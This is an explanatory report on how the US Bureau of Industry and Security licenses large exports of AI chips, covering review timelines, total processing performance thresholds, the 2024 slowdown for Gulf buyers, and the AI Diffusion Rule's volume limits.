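# Export licensing for large AI chip shipments and the definition of a large shipment

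## How the US government reviews a licence for AI chips

The United States controls exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence models. Two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, design most of these chips, and data centre operators order them by the thousand. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship them to many countries and buyers. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. A licence for an order of thousands of chips can take months. Officials examine the largest orders most closely, but the rules have often not stated what size of order triggers the extra review. A company planning a data centre abroad may find out whether its order will get that review only after it has applied.

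The review procedure is based on Executive Order 12981 of December 1995, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit of BIS. The detailed rules are in section 750.4 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The procedure is much older than the chip controls, which date from October 2022 and which BIS has rewritten several times since.

### When an AI chip needs a licence

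Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who ultimately owns the buyer, and what the buyer will do with it.

Every item on the US control list has a classification number. In October 2022, in a rule aimed at China, BIS created 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A year later BIS (2023) rewrote 3A090 and added ".z" paragraphs to nine other classification numbers. The .z paragraphs cover products classified under those other numbers that contain or match a controlled chip, such as a server already classified as an encryption product. In this report "AI chip" means anything covered by these classifications, whether a bare processor or a server.

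The 2022 version of 3A090 combined a chip's computing power with the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links and nearly the same computing power. The 2023 rewrite dropped the link-speed test and put most of the weight on a single measure, total processing performance (TPP). The definition sits in a technical note to 3A090, and the formula is short:

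TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count one multiply-and-add as two operations. A manufacturer's published figure already includes that factor, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

Nvidia's H100, a standard data centre chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip runs at half the speed at 16 bits, and TPP includes the bit length so that the result is the same. The 1,979 figure is the "dense" rate, which the EAR use. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros. The H100 falls into 3A090.a, the more tightly controlled paragraph, because its TPP is more than three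 times the 4,800 threshold that the 2023 rule sets for data centre chips. A data centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into 3A090.a if its performance per unit of area is high enough.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of every chip in a shipment, site or allocation. Ten thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million.

The licence requirement also depends on the destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups by risk. Group A:5 contains the closest US partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and A:6 contains friendly states that are less close. The D groups list countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The October 2022 rule applied to China, and in 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to every country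 in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. The extension covered the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are in D:4, but not Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

Most close allies need no licence for AI chips. For a few months in 2025 it looked as though they would, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Complaints about "allied delay" therefore mainly concern less close partners. These have included the Gulf states throughout and, more recently, Southeast Asia, since BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, along with Brazil, to the countries that need a licence.

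An exporter needs a licence to ship to a buyer anywhere, even in London or Tokyo, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A shipment to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Germany therefore needs one. This requirement has applied since November 2023. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another section of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters began asking whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it still applied.

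The last factor is end use. An exporter that knows a chip will go to a forbidden use needs a licence even if the destination and ownership raise no problem. Until recently, the forbidden uses were mostly certain supercomputers, chip factories and military work. The November 2026 rule added data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP, roughly 758 H100s.

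### Ways round the individual licence, and the starting presumption

Exporters can ship some chips that would otherwise need a licence under a licence exception, a standing permission to export if the shipment meets stated conditions. The 2023 rule created the Notified Advanced Computing exception, under which exporters of certain less powerful chips notify BIS before a sale. The November 2026 rule removed several exceptions introduced with the AI Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster note, kept one for chips sent abroad as part of their manufacture.

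A data centre can also seek approval for itself. Under the validated end user programme, which BIS opened to data centres in October 2024, the government vets a buyer once. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, American exporters can then ship to the approved site under a general authorisation, without a licence for each order. The initial review of the site's physical and computer security is demanding. Under the EAR, applicants should receive an answer within 30 days.

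For everyone else, much depends on the review policy, the presumption officials start from. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for shipments to D:5 countries and Macau. For the other countries it covered, it set a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Some items got case-by-case review, where officials judge each application on its facts without a presumption. In January 2026 BIS moved some exports to China from denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury put the ceiling for that treatment at a TPP of 21,000 per chip, with a separate limit on memory speed.

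In 2023, an Emirati or Saudi buyer with no Chinese parent formally had a presumption of approval, whatever the size of its order. Under such a presumption, officials are expected to favour granting the licence, but they are not obliged to decide quickly.

### What the exporter files

Suppose an American server maker wants to send those 10,000 H100s to a data centre in the Gulf. It applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and names the items, the end use and every party to the deal, including the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods).

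Licence applications for AI chips must meet two extra requirements, both listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, a copy of the regulation current to late August 2026. The applicant must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which may be conditional on the licence, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity in it. A company therefore can't easily get permission for 50,000 chips and look for customers afterwards. The applicant must also state the aggregate TPP of each item on the application.

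It is unclear whether the second requirement still applies after the November 2026 rule. That rule amends part 748 of the EAR, which contains the requirement, and removes most of what the AI Diffusion Rule had added. The TPP paragraph may have been removed too, because it refers to countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation", and the Diffusion Rule introduced those allocations. But BIS now uses aggregate TPP to decide which data centres need a licence, so reviewers will want the figure either way, and applicants would be sensible to keep supplying it.

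### Ninety days on paper

The review period starts when BIS registers the application by entering it in its processing system. BIS may return a defective application before registering it, in which case the review period has not started.

BIS then has nine days for a first pass. It checks the classification and asks for missing documents. If no licence is necessary it sends the application back with a note to that effect. Otherwise it can approve, warn the applicant that it intends to deny, or refer the case to other departments. A large chip order is likely to go to referral, because the chip controls rest on what the EAR call regional stability, and BIS's *Part 750* lists that among the main concerns of both the Defense Department and the State Department. The Energy Department looks chiefly for nuclear risks. (The text also gives a say to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which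 closed in 1999.)

The departments receive the file at the same time and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. A department that sends no properly supported recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Four standing groups of specialists can advise on missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing satellites, but there is no equivalent group for computing.

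If the departments agree, the matter should be over by about day 39. If they don't, it goes up a ladder.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Referral | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
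| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Head of the department that disagrees | 5 | 90 |

The Operating Committee brings together officials from the reviewing departments. Its chair, a Commerce appointee, hears their views, and the applicant can present its case in person at an open session. The chair then decides alone. This gives Commerce an advantage in close cases, because a department that disagrees must escalate before anyone votes. It has five days to do so, and the request must come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in that post. The next level, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, decides by majority vote. The head of the department must personally sign any further appeal, which goes first to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce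 and then to the President. Few departments will want to use a cabinet secretary's time on one customer's order, but they might make an exception for an order large enough to shape another country's computing industry.

The stages add up to exactly 90 days, which is also the overall limit for BIS to resolve the application or refer it to the President. On a literal reading, disagreement between departments can delay an application by at most 51 days. The timetable in section 750.4 is the same regardless of the number of chips.

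### What stops the clock

The 90-day period excludes much of the waiting time, and most of the exclusions are for delays that a large order to a new buyer tends to cause.

Questions are the most common reason for excluding time from the review period. When BIS asks the applicant for more information, or for agreement to a proposed condition, the wait for a reply can be excluded. The regulation treats the applicant as having agreed to this delay, although an applicant who wants the licence has little choice. A reviewing department can also report, within ten days of receiving a file, that information is missing, and the time until the answer arrives is then excluded.

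BIS may also want a pre-licence check, in which American officials confirm that the buyer exists, is reliable, and is what the application describes. Officials must request the check within five days of deciding they need it, and must report their analysis within five days of completing it. The check itself has no time limit. If the host government or the buyer prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

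BIS will sometimes reject an application unless the buyer's government gives an assurance that the chips will go to a suitable use. The regulation allows five days to send the request for an assurance to the Secretary of State, ten more for the Secretary to raise it with the other government, and five to issue the licence once the assurance arrives. The other government can take as long as it likes to answer, and that wait is excluded from the time limit on the review. This may be the most important exclusion for a data centre backed by a Gulf state, because the assurance can become part of a wider negotiation that has little to do with the particular order.

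Because some delays are permitted, an application can take far longer than 90 days without anyone breaking the rule in section 750.4. If BIS overruns the 90 days without a permitted reason, the applicant still does not receive a licence by default. Staffing also limits how quickly BIS can review applications. GAO found that Export Administration, the arm of BIS that reviews licences, had 217 positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, even though BIS took on responsibility for a large category of firearms and new controls on Russia and China during that time.

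BIS can also send an application back without approving or denying it, typically because the application has a gap that BIS could not get the applicant to fill. This is called "returned without action". BIS must name the deficiency and say how to correct it. The applicant may file again, but the new filing counts as a new application and the review period restarts. Statistics on processing times can therefore understate how long companies wait, because a ten-month wait over two filings may appear as two shorter cases.

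Before denying a licence, BIS sends the applicant a letter saying that it intends to do so. The letter gives the legal basis, BIS's reasons as far as national security permits, and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise by the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

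### What reviewers ask about a very large order

The special filing instructions for AI chips require little beyond the purchase order and the TPP figure. The harder part of the review is BIS's general duty to examine the end use and the reliability of each party, using whatever intelligence the government holds. These checks matter more for larger orders, because a single unreliable buyer could then supply a prohibited customer with enough computing power to train an advanced model.

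Reviewers look at ownership early because of the headquarters test. A new data centre company may have a sovereign wealth fund, several private investors and a foreign technology partner behind it, and reviewers need to know whether control leads back to a D:5 country. The November 2026 rule also requires exporters and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

Reviewers also want to know who can access the hardware. An EAR rule that predates the AI chip rules requires applications for certain high-performance computers going to listed countries to include a security safeguard plan signed by the end user. The validated end user programme addresses the same issue for AI data centres in more depth.

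Remote access is harder to regulate because the chips don't have to move. A company in China can rent time on chips in a third country and train a model there. For years the EAR did not cover this. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The government could still refuse to license the hardware, or license it on condition that the operator kept certain customers out. Before November 2026, if a data centre was in a country where the chips needed a licence, the hardware licence was the obvious place to settle who could rent them, which probably explains some of the care officials took over it.

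Resale raises the risk of diversion, the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. A licence covers only the items, parties and end use in the application, so it doesn't cover resale to anyone the application didn't name. BIS can visit after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be. It can revoke a licence without notice, and a licence based on a false statement is void from the day of issue.

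Licence conditions make an applicant's answers binding. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on sales to China, shows that a licence can cap volume as well as govern conduct. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show, among other things, that filling Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The Federal Register text caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States. The consignee must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely. These terms are for China, and an exporter to the Gulf wouldn't necessarily face the same ones.

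Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions it removed were redundant or inconsistent with its standard licence terms. GAO recommended that BIS consult the departments before changing conditions, and Commerce agreed.

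## The 2024 slowdown in AI chip licences for the Gulf

The US began requiring licences for some AI chip exports to the Middle East in the summer of 2023, a few months before BIS published a rule about it. Nvidia disclosed in a filing dated 28 August 2023 that the requirement covered some A100 and newer H100 products going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason. According to Reuters' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD*, AMD received similar restrictions in an "informed letter", which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. The Commerce Department denied that it had stopped sales to the region, but would not say whether particular companies faced new requirements.

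The sums involved were still modest. Nvidia sold $13.5 billion of products in the quarter ending in July 2023. All countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan together accounted for about 13.9% of that, or a little under $1.9 billion, which included an undisclosed amount from the Middle East.

In October 2023 BIS wrote the licence requirement into the EAR when it extended the chip controls to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The terms were fairly generous on paper, because applications to supply Gulf buyers with no Chinese parent had a presumption of approval.

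Gulf demand then grew, as the Emirati and Saudi governments were competing to lead the region in AI and wanted to make their economies less dependent on oil. The best-known buyer was G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had previously worked with the Chinese firm Huawei. Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, as ThePrint reported, and G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese. Export licences were a major part of the investment negotiations, so slow licensing could delay the partnership as well as the chips.

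### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

Bloomberg reported on 30 May 2024 that US officials had slowed licensing of large-scale AI chip shipments to the Middle East by exporters including Nvidia and AMD. Officials were conducting a national security review of AI development in the region and paying particular attention to high-volume sales.

Bloomberg's sources did not know how long the review would take, "nor is there a concrete definition of what constitutes a large shipment". They gave no approximate figure and did not say whether officials measured a shipment's size by number of chips, computing power or value.

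All of this came from people who asked Bloomberg not to name them because the discussions were private, and some details had fewer sources than others. Some of the sources said that officials had delayed licence applications or not responded to them over the previous several weeks. Only one said that these included attempted sales to customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras declined to comment. Some later coverage claimed more than Bloomberg had reported. Shilov, in *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East*, wrote that officials had delayed or ignored applications from all four companies, but Bloomberg had mentioned Intel and Cerebras only as makers of similar chips that had declined to comment.

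The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied a slowdown. It told Bloomberg that its highest priority was "protecting national security", that it conducted "extensive due diligence through an interagency process" on the most advanced technologies, and that it remained committed to working with its partners in the Middle East. The statement did not mention the size of orders.

BIS published no rule or notice setting out the slowdown, so the published terms for a Gulf buyer were the same in May 2024 as in the previous autumn, even if its application was moving much more slowly. BIS didn't need a rule or notice, because several weeks without an answer is well within the 90 days that the EAR allow, which exclude any time when officials pause the count.

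Bloomberg's sources said the slowdown was meant to give Washington time to develop a strategy for deploying advanced chips abroad. That included negotiating who would manage and secure the sites where companies train AI models. Thea Kendler, who led export administration at the Commerce Department, had visited the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait earlier that month as part of the discussions. Another person told Bloomberg that, while in the Emirates, she had indicated progress on cooperation over chip controls.

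### What officials feared

Friedland (2024), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that policymakers had become increasingly concerned that some chips bound for the Middle East were really destined for China. Shilov doubted that buyers would resell the chips, because a company equipping a data centre has no business reason to sell the hardware. That is reasonable for a genuine operator, but a broker or shell company posing as one has no data centre business to protect.

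Chinese companies could also rent time on the chips in a Gulf data centre. The EAR did not yet cover such rentals, so unless the licence restricted the operator's customers, the US government would have had much less control over who used the chips once they arrived.

The security of the sites was a separate problem. BIS argued later that year that advanced AI models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and could improve military planning. A site big enough to train such a model would probably also store it, and an intruder could copy the model without taking any chips. This may be why the negotiations covered the management of the sites as well as who the buyers were.

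Senior Emirati and Saudi officials and companies had said that they would keep Chinese supply chains separate, or give up Chinese technology entirely, if Washington asked. Yet Saudi Arabia had just agreed a deal for the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to build a research centre in Riyadh. American officials had reasons not to refuse the orders outright. Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* quoted Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, who described G42's choice of Microsoft over Huawei as "generally a positive development" that the government wanted to encourage. Delay let officials postpone the choice between approving very large sales and pushing the buyers back towards Chinese suppliers.

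### The data centre programme of October 2024

BIS made its first formal response on 30 September 2024, four months after Bloomberg's report, when it announced that it was opening its validated end user programme to data centres. The rule took effect on 2 October. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* noted that Kendler had said in April, before the slowdown was reported, that BIS wanted to expand the programme so that more exporters could sell to credible foreign customers without first applying for a licence.

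The existing programme covered buyers in China and India, including the Chinese factories of the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS published the new terms in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). A data centre could qualify in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except those in group D:5. Either the operator or an exporter acting on its behalf could apply.

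The application was much more detailed than one for an ordinary chip licence. It had to include:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or some exceptional circumstance prevented it;
- any business with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists;
- the physical security of each site, and the rules on which employees could enter it or log in to its systems;
- a cybersecurity plan, and a plan showing how much computing power each type of use required;
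- the network's design and service providers, and the steps taken to keep prohibited suppliers out of the supply chain.

In addition to assessing the operator, reviewers would consider whether the host country had given assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. BIS told interested companies that their national governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments to provide these assurances. A private data centre company in Riyadh, for example, would have needed the Saudi government to negotiate on its behalf.

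A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided each case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a buyer but only a majority to remove one. An ordinary licence is easier to approve because the chair of the Operating Committee can grant it over another department's objection. The committee has 30 days to decide once all the departments have a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as it can with a licence.

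An approved operator would receive a letter listing the items it could import and the conditions attached. BIS's examples of conditions included barring anyone who worked for a blacklisted company and admitting American inspectors to the site. The operator also had to report to BIS every January and July on its stock of chips, when each item arrived and who received it, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with its share. It could move chips between its own approved sites in the same country, but needed separate permission to send them abroad.

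BIS moved its review from the shipment to the buyer. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it promised approved operators "predictable" access to equipment. Before the first delivery, the exporter had to obtain a certificate from the operator about how it would use the chips and comply with the programme. The exporter could then keep shipping without asking BIS to approve each order, but had to notify the operator of what it sent.

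The programme did not define what counted as a large shipment. An official quoted by Silicon UK said that it would limit the quantity and type of technology going to each data centre, but BIS put no figure in the rule. Another possible condition was a ban on supplying computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to countries or organisations of concern, and BIS did not publish those thresholds either. An operator could learn its limits from its letter once approved, but could not look them up while deciding whether to apply or how large a site to build.

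### Whether anyone was approved

BIS estimated in the rule that it would bring in ten applications. On 4 February 2025, BIS's list of validated end users included no data centres approved under the new programme. Every entry was of the older, general type, and every approved site was in China or India.

The empty list doesn't prove that BIS was turning applicants away, because four months is a short time for a process that involves a foreign government's assurances and a unanimous vote. Some operators may have held back because BIS had said at the launch that further rules and guidance were coming. BIS (2025) revised the programme in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, little more than three months after launching it. It is less clear whether any data centre gained approval after February 2025. G42, an obvious candidate, obtained licence-free access in July 2026 through a separate list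 of Emirati buyers.

A data centre that did not join the programme, or that the committee turned down, could still buy chips under individual licences. BIS specified that a refusal would not create new licence requirements or make the buyer ineligible for ordinary licences. But the buyer would return to the licensing queue, and officials still had not defined a large shipment.

### Smaller orders and split orders

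If a Saudi operator had wanted 10,000 H100s in mid-2024, its supplier could have applied to ship them all at once or filed ten applications for 1,000 each. The smaller applications might have moved at normal speed if officials judged the size of each one, but splitting the order would not have helped if they added up everything bound for the same ultimate consignee. It would also have given the reviewing departments ten files to read instead of one, and might have looked like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

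The supplier had little information to help it choose between these. Bloomberg had described a focus on "high-volume sales", which suggests that the size of each sale mattered. But the fears about remote use and site security were about the total computing power in one place, which is the same whether the chips arrive in one delivery or ten. Officials who shared those fears would have had good reason to add the orders together.

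Cutting the order was also risky, because an operator that settled for 2,000 chips could not know whether that was small enough, or whether officials were using a fixed cut-off at all. It also could not tell whether switching to a less powerful chip would help. Ten thousand A100s have less than a third of the aggregate TPP of 10,000 H100s, so the switch would have greatly reduced the order's computing power but not its number of chips. Bloomberg did not report whether modest orders to the same countries were still getting licences at the usual speed, so applicants could not learn the answer from the press either.

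## The numerical limits of the AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

Five days before President Biden left office, BIS set figures for what it had left undefined in 2024. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, contained volume thresholds for single shipments, buyers, whole countries and the worldwide operations of cloud companies. It remains the most detailed attempt to define numerically what counts as a small, medium or large quantity of AI chips. Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. BIS confirmed in November 2026 that it had never enforced the rule.

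### Three groups of countries

The rule extended the licence requirement for the more powerful AI chips, those in 3A090.a and the matching server categories, to every country. BIS then relaxed the requirement by different amounts, depending on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters.

The rule gave its easiest terms to 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let a company with its premises and headquarters in this group buy any number of chips without a licence. BIS kept the presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau.

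Every other country fell into a middle group, which included the Gulf states, India, Israel and Singapore. It also included 19 NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal, whose companies had been buying these chips without a licence. Most of the numerical limits applied to this group.

| Aggregate TPP | Who the limit applied to | What BIS would have counted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | Exporters using the low-performance exception | One shipment | Exporter notifies BIS before shipping |
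| 26.9 million | Each buyer using that exception | A calendar year's total | Buyer needs a licence or validated status for more |
| 253 million | Buyers in the favoured group | A running total with no stated period | Exporter sends BIS the buyer's certificate in advance |
| 790 million | Each middle-group country | Chips licensed from 2025 to 2027 | BIS refuses further licences |
| 633 million, rising to 5.06 billion | Each national validated end user, per country | The stock installed in a given quarter | Company can install no more |
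| 25% of the company's total | Universal validated end users | A share of the stock owned worldwide | Company can place no more outside the favoured group |

### A Polish company's first orders

Suppose a Polish-owned company near Kraków wanted 150 H100s for a small data centre. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 2.4 million, so the company could have bought them under the low-performance exception without waiting for approval. Despite its name, the exception covered the most powerful chips on the market and limited only the total quantity. The company would have signed a certificate that the order kept it within its yearly limit, and its American supplier would have sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping.

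If the company then ordered 1,000 more H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, the supplier would also have had to email BIS before shipping, because the shipment was over 3.2 million TPP. BIS set no waiting period after the email and did not have to reply.

The company's total for the year would then have been 18.2 million. A third order, for another 1,000 chips, would have taken the total over the 26.9 million limit. The company could have bought about 550 of them under the exception and applied for a licence for the rest, or waited until January, when the count reset to zero.

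In 2024, a buyer could not tell whether officials would add up a split order. For this exception, the 2025 rule counted deliveries from every supplier towards the same limit. BIS also defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a company could not have raised its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries. It could have accumulated more chips by ordering in several years, because the limit applied to a year's purchases and not to what the company already owned. A buyer could have taken delivery of almost 54 million TPP within a few weeks, half in December and half in January.

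It is unclear whether a Gulf buyer could have used the exception. BIS described it as open to every destination outside D:5 and Macau. But another section of the EAR lists the only exceptions exporters may use for AI chips going to D:1 and D:4 countries, and BIS left this exception out when it amended that list. Read literally, the amended list ruled out using the exception for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

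### Licences and the country allocation

For the chips that didn't fit under the exception, the Polish company's supplier would have filed an ordinary licence application with a purchase order and the aggregate TPP. The third order would have moved the company from no wait to a review that can last 90 days or more. The licence would generally have been valid for one year instead of the usual four, which is awkward for a data centre that receives its chips in stages.

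Poland, like every other middle-group country, could have received up to 790 million TPP under licence between 2025 and the end of 2027. BIS would have presumed approval as long as some of that allocation was left. Small purchases under the exception would not have counted against it, because BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed.

If the company had instead planned a much larger site with 45,000 H100s, or about 712 million TPP, the order would have fitted within Poland's allocation only if licences for all other chips going there came to less than about 78 million TPP. Once the allocation ran out, BIS would have reviewed further applications under a policy of denial. The same application might therefore have succeeded in March and failed in September, even if nothing about the buyer or its security had changed. BIS promised to publish how much of each allocation had been used,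 so the company could have checked before applying.

BIS was prepared to raise the allocation of a country such as Poland by up to 100%, to a total processing performance of 1.58 billion, if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. An applicant could start this process by naming the officials the US government should contact, but it couldn't give the assurances itself. BIS had listed no countries with a higher allocation when it published the rule.

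BIS was inconsistent about what the allocation of 790 million TPP measured. It called the allocation a "cumulative installed base", meaning the chips in a country at a given time, and chips that failed or left the country were supposed to be subtracted. But BIS excluded chips exported before 2025, so thousands of older chips already running in Poland would not have counted. It also planned to track the total by adding up the licences it issued, so a licensed chip that never arrived would have counted until somebody corrected the figure.

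### Validated end users

The company could have avoided the country allocation by becoming a national validated end user. BIS had split the October 2024 data centre programme into a national class, which required a separate approval for each country, and a universal class for companies from the United States and the favoured group.

The application was far heavier than a licence application. In addition to the customer lists and site plans that BIS already required, the company would have had to:

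- meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, with an outside assessor confirming this every year;
- build server rooms without windows, and have either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response;
- show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese and other D:5 suppliers;
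- explain how it could prove that the chips were still in Poland, for instance by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

The requirements on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting had a later deadline, January 2026. BIS's guidelines also made approval depend on an arrangement between the two governments, although elsewhere in the rule BIS wrote only that it might seek one. The committee still had 30 days to decide, but a Polish company could not have controlled how long the governments took to negotiate.

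In return it would have received its own ceiling, outside Poland's allocation. The ceiling for each company in each country was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 316.5 million a quarter until early 2026 and by 791 million a quarter after that, reaching 5.06 billion for 2027. The ceiling applied to the total installed at the time, so a company with 900 million in the second quarter of 2025, when the ceiling was 949.5 million, could have added only 49.5 million. The planned site of 45,000 chips would have exceeded the ceiling in the first quarter of 2025 but fitted within it from the second quarter onwards.

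The rule also controlled the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, if the developer had used at least 10^26 operations to train the model and had not published the weights. Even validated end users needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside the favoured group.

An American cloud company with universal status could place up to 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the favoured group, with no more than 7% in any one country there, such as Poland. It had to keep at least half in the United States. The maximum size of a site therefore depended on its owner's total computing power. A company with 10 billion TPP worldwide could have installed up to 700 million in Poland, while one with 1 billion could have installed only 70 million. One approval covered all of a company's sites, but the company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips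 went to a new site.

The 253 million threshold would not have affected the Polish company, because it applied only under the exception for the favoured group. A German-owned company in Germany had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Its supplier had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253 million, and then before the first shipment. This works for a single very large order, but it is less clear what a supplier should have done about a customer that reached 253 million gradually over several years.

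### Why BIS chose these limits

Earlier chip controls had dealt with small numbers of chips going to countries of concern, but in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS addressed large numbers going anywhere else. BIS gave two main reasons. The first was that Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. The second was that training the most advanced models required large clusters of chips, so controlling where the clusters went would influence where developers could build and store those models. The rule did not restrict people abroad from using the models over the internet.

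BIS explained the general levels of the limits better than the exact figures. It set the low-performance exception "well below" the amount needed to train the most advanced models, and it intended the country allocations to let buyers develop any model short of the frontier. It was most specific about the ceilings for national validated end users. It based these on the expected growth of the largest training clusters and set them about 12 months behind those clusters. It did not publish the calculation, and it offered no comparable explanation for the 253 million figure or for the 25% and 7% shares.

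BIS also presented the figures as a benefit to industry, because companies would know the limits three years ahead. This was an improvement on the situation in 2024. The Polish company could have quickly worked out which procedure applied to each of its orders.

### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, filed its objections on 15 April, a month before the compliance date. It complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry and had relied on poor data. Its members had an interest in selling more chips, but several of its objections were about whether the limits would achieve their purpose.

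The association objected mainly to the country allocations, which would have given India and Luxembourg the same amount despite their very different populations and computing needs. It also predicted that companies would apply early, and for more than they needed, to secure a share of the allocation and shut out competitors. The purchase order requirement and one-year licences would have discouraged speculative applications, but genuine buyers would still have had reason to compete to apply early, and a single large cloud company could still have taken a small country's whole allocation. BIS also answered that companies could become validated end users. The association thought the universal class of validated end users would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies, which is plausible given the heavy security requirements.

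BIS had written that the rule would not affect "the vast majority of AI technology". The association called this simply incorrect, because the worldwide requirement covered many mainstream products, including older chips used in gaming, education and agriculture. This objection was overstated for consumer products, because another exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and BIS had extended it to every country outside D:5 and Macau. A powerful gaming card could therefore have gone to Poland without a licence. The objection was fairer for older data centre chips. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above the 4,800 threshold, so a university buying a few dozen would have had to sign the certificate for the low-performance exception.

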